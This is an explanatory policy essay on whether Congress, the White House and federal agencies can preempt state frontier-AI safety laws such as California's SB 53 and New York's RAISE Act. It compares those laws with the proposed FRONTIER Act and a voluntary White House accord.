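The Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law, so Congress can preempt state rules by saying so in a statute. Even if a statute doesn't mention state law, courts may hold that it displaces a state rule that conflicts with it, for example because a company could not obey both. Federal agencies can also preempt state law through regulations, but only within the powers Congress has given them.

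An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law. A president can use one to send government lawyers to court or to attach conditions to some federal money.

A preemptive statute can set a floor that states may exceed, set a ceiling that they may not, or block state laws without replacing them. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025 would have come close to the last option. It would probably have blocked SB 53, which Newsom signed about three months later.

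### Pressure without a statute

On December 11 of that year, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, a federal program that pays for broadband networks, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The affected "non-deployment" funds are those that states do not need for building the networks.

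Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), responded that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that the order cannot legally do this, but a state could still weaken a law to avoid a lawsuit or keep its broadband money. Utah's transparency bill died after the administration wrote to a state senate leader opposing it, even though the White House had no power to veto the bill.

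On March 20, 2026, the White House proposed a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement arguing that existing federal law displaces conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) replied that the commission has no authority to displace state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast.

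A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law and would not bind a court. The theory is also hard to apply to SB 53. The FTC polices deceptive business practices, and a developer can publish a safety framework, follow it and avoid misleading people without breaking any federal rule against deception.

### Has the task force challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act?

No federal suit against either law appears to have become public by early December 2026. Then-Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on January 9, eight days after SB 53 took effect. The Justice Department intervened against Colorado's AI Act instead.

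Attorney General Todd Blanche has since folded the group into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force also coordinates criminal and civil cases over the misuse of AI. Blanche's October 13 memorandum, quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, keeps a role for the task force in the department's civil litigation and in promoting innovation "without burdensome regulation". The department could therefore still sue California or New York, although challenging state laws is no longer the group's only job.

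### The Colorado case and the constitutional arguments

Colorado's 2024 act regulated AI systems that help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and it required developers to disclose information about their systems. Musk's company xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the challenge. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast describes the new law as notice-based and quotes EPIC's criticism that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

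The case therefore set no precedent. It may have encouraged Colorado to retreat, but businesses had been pressing the state to rewrite the act before the suits began.

Colorado's act could be challenged on equal-protection grounds because it dealt with discrimination. A challenger could argue that the duty to prevent unequal results pushed companies to treat people differently by race or sex. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no similar provision to challenge, but two other constitutional arguments against Colorado's act could apply to them.

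The First Amendment limits a state's power to compel a company's speech as well as its power to silence the company. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about advertising, courts are fairly tolerant of rules that make businesses disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what they sell. They are much less tolerant when a state forces a company to give its opinion on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech.

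A developer could compare SB 53 to that law, since a framework has to explain how the company thinks about disasters that have never happened. California could answer that SB 53 requires a company to disclose information about its own products and procedures, and lets it choose its own thresholds. This argument is particularly good for incident reports, which describe events and go to officials in confidence. Letting companies choose their own thresholds makes SB 53 weak as regulation but could help it survive in court. A law that made developers publish a justification for every release, as the July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have, would be easier to attack.

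The other argument is that the state laws interfere with interstate commerce. Even without a federal statute, courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses, or that burdens trade between states far more than its local benefits justify. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's rules on how farmers raise pigs whose meat is sold there, even though most of those farmers were in other states. SB 53 treats developers alike wherever they are based, and publishing a document, as it requires, is a lighter burden than following the pork rules. Illinois's audits cost more than publishing, but they also apply equally to in-state and out-of-state developers.

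### The three-year freeze

Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026. The draft would have required large frontier developers to plan for catastrophic risks before releasing new models and to report critical safety incidents to a federal center, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

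Readers disagreed about what that phrase covered. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would not override the state frontier laws, while DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could preempt all three. DLA Piper's reading fits the wording better, because SB 53 requires developers to write and follow procedures for the models they build. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Trahan's office also said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized".

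On June 16, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the freeze. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The legislators feared technology companies would use the provision to challenge many kinds of state law in court. The draft preserved privacy, civil rights and consumer protection laws that apply to everyone, but a company could still have argued that a particular law really targeted model development.

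### What the FRONTIER Act would put in place of SB 53

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills and introduced its safety rules as the FRONTIER Act on July 23. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and catastrophic risk, with some changes, but would give the federal government far more power than SB 53 gives California.

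| Subject | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with heavier duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| Content of the framework | The developer chooses its own standards | Federal regulations set minimum requirements |
| Independent compliance audit | No | Yearly |
| Outside judgment on whether safeguards are adequate | No | Yes, for developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
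| Theft of model weights, or loss of control | Reportable only after death or bodily injury | Reportable without any injury |
| Power to halt a model | None | Orders from the Secretary of Commerce if catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an order |

The yearly audit would check whether a developer had followed its framework, including its promises about protecting model weights, so it would partly serve as an independent security audit. Like the Illinois audit, it could miss a framework that was too weak. The bill addresses that problem with the federal minimum requirements and a second check on the very largest developers.

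Those developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their safeguards were good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. No enacted state law requires an outsider to judge that. The verifier would have to rely on uncertain estimates to weigh, for example, faster drug research against a small chance of an epidemic.

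A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed if the secretary made a new finding. This power is narrower than SB 1047's release ban, which covered unreasonable risks even if they weren't imminent, but it would let officials act before anyone was hurt. It would also leave the decision to one presidential appointee, who might choose never to use the power.

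The advocacy group ARI titled its 2026 assessment *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date".

### What the states would lose

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the preemption clause is "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Section 9 of the bill would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting.

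California could argue that SB 53's duties are not "new" because they predate the federal act. But the ban on enforcement would have little effect if it exempted every existing law, and a court might consider the sponsors' stated purpose.

Unlike the June draft, section 9 has no expiry date, so the bill as introduced would bind states until Congress changed it. Keith reported that Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year preemption provision at a panel in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

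The clause would also take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors. If the bill had become law on January 1, 2027, states could have lost the power to enforce their own framework rules that day, and developers could have waited until January 2028 to publish under the federal rules. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked the sponsors to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

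The federal duties would apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. Section 9, however, would ban states from requiring reports of incidents involving any AI model. This would leave another gap, because neither federal nor state law would require the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold to report incidents.

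States would keep some powers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue for civil penalties. Section 9 preserves general laws that do not target AI developers, so the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance claims in California's suit against OpenAI should remain available. SB 53's whistleblower rules also seem to fall outside the three areas.

A state ban on releasing dangerous models might also survive. Section 9 covers disclosures, audits and reports, and a ban that requires none of these does not fit easily into that list. Developers would argue that such a ban interfered with the federal system of emergency orders, and a judge might agree. But under the bill's wording, New York would find it harder to keep its disclosure law than to revive the release ban that Hochul removed.

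### Turning the ceiling into a floor

The November elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

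Trahan had not released the full text of the proposal by the end of November, and its effect would depend on how courts compared state and federal law. For example, a state might require incident reports within a day but no audits, while the federal law allows three days and requires audits. If courts compared the laws as a whole, they might find the state law weaker, and the federal law would replace all of it. If they compared each provision, the state could keep its one-day deadline. New York and Illinois could then keep adding duties wherever they thought Congress had neglected an area.

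Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. The current bill will expire with this Congress in early January, so supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### A voluntary accord

The administration also has a national arrangement that doesn't need a vote in Congress. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

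On paper the accord goes beyond SB 53, which requires no auditor, and it includes Nvidia, best known for making chips. But a company that abandoned the accord would face only criticism, as the Seoul signatories did, while a large developer that ignores its SB 53 framework can be fined. The accord cannot displace state law. State law could even give it some force, since a developer that falsely claimed to follow the accord's controls on catastrophic risk might violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements. The accord would do more damage to the state laws if Congress treated it as an adequate replacement.

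### Patchwork, model or ceiling?

Technology companies argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive and confusing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would improve the federal government's finances by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

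Those figures cover every kind of AI law, and most of the problem lies outside frontier safety. Matt Schruers, who leads the CCIA, cited states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. The three frontier laws create no such contradiction. A developer can use the same facts to meet New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline, and OpenAI has written one framework for all three states. Schruers also worries about small businesses, but these laws place their heaviest duties on large companies.

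The patchwork argument becomes more persuasive as state laws get stricter. If one large state banned a model that the others allowed, its developer might withhold the model everywhere, and one state's judges would have decided for the whole country. Epidemics and cyberattacks also cross state lines. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, accepts that the federal government should handle such catastrophic risks.

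People who want SB 53 as the national model can point out that companies already comply with its format and that two other states have adopted it. A federal version would cover developers everywhere and end any doubt about a state's power to regulate them. The FRONTIER Act shows that Congress could use SB 53's structure and add much stronger duties. Butler would go further in that direction, and told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts in the ordinary way.

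The danger is that Congress might copy SB 53 and forbid anything stricter. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner. She exaggerated when she added that the public would get nothing in return, since the draft included federal safety plans and incident reports. But her main concern applies to any ceiling, however strict it is at first. After the attack on Hugging Face showed how narrow SB 53's reporting rule was, California officials recommended a broader one within about four months. Under a federal ceiling, California would have had to wait for Congress to fix the rule, and by early December 2026 Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.
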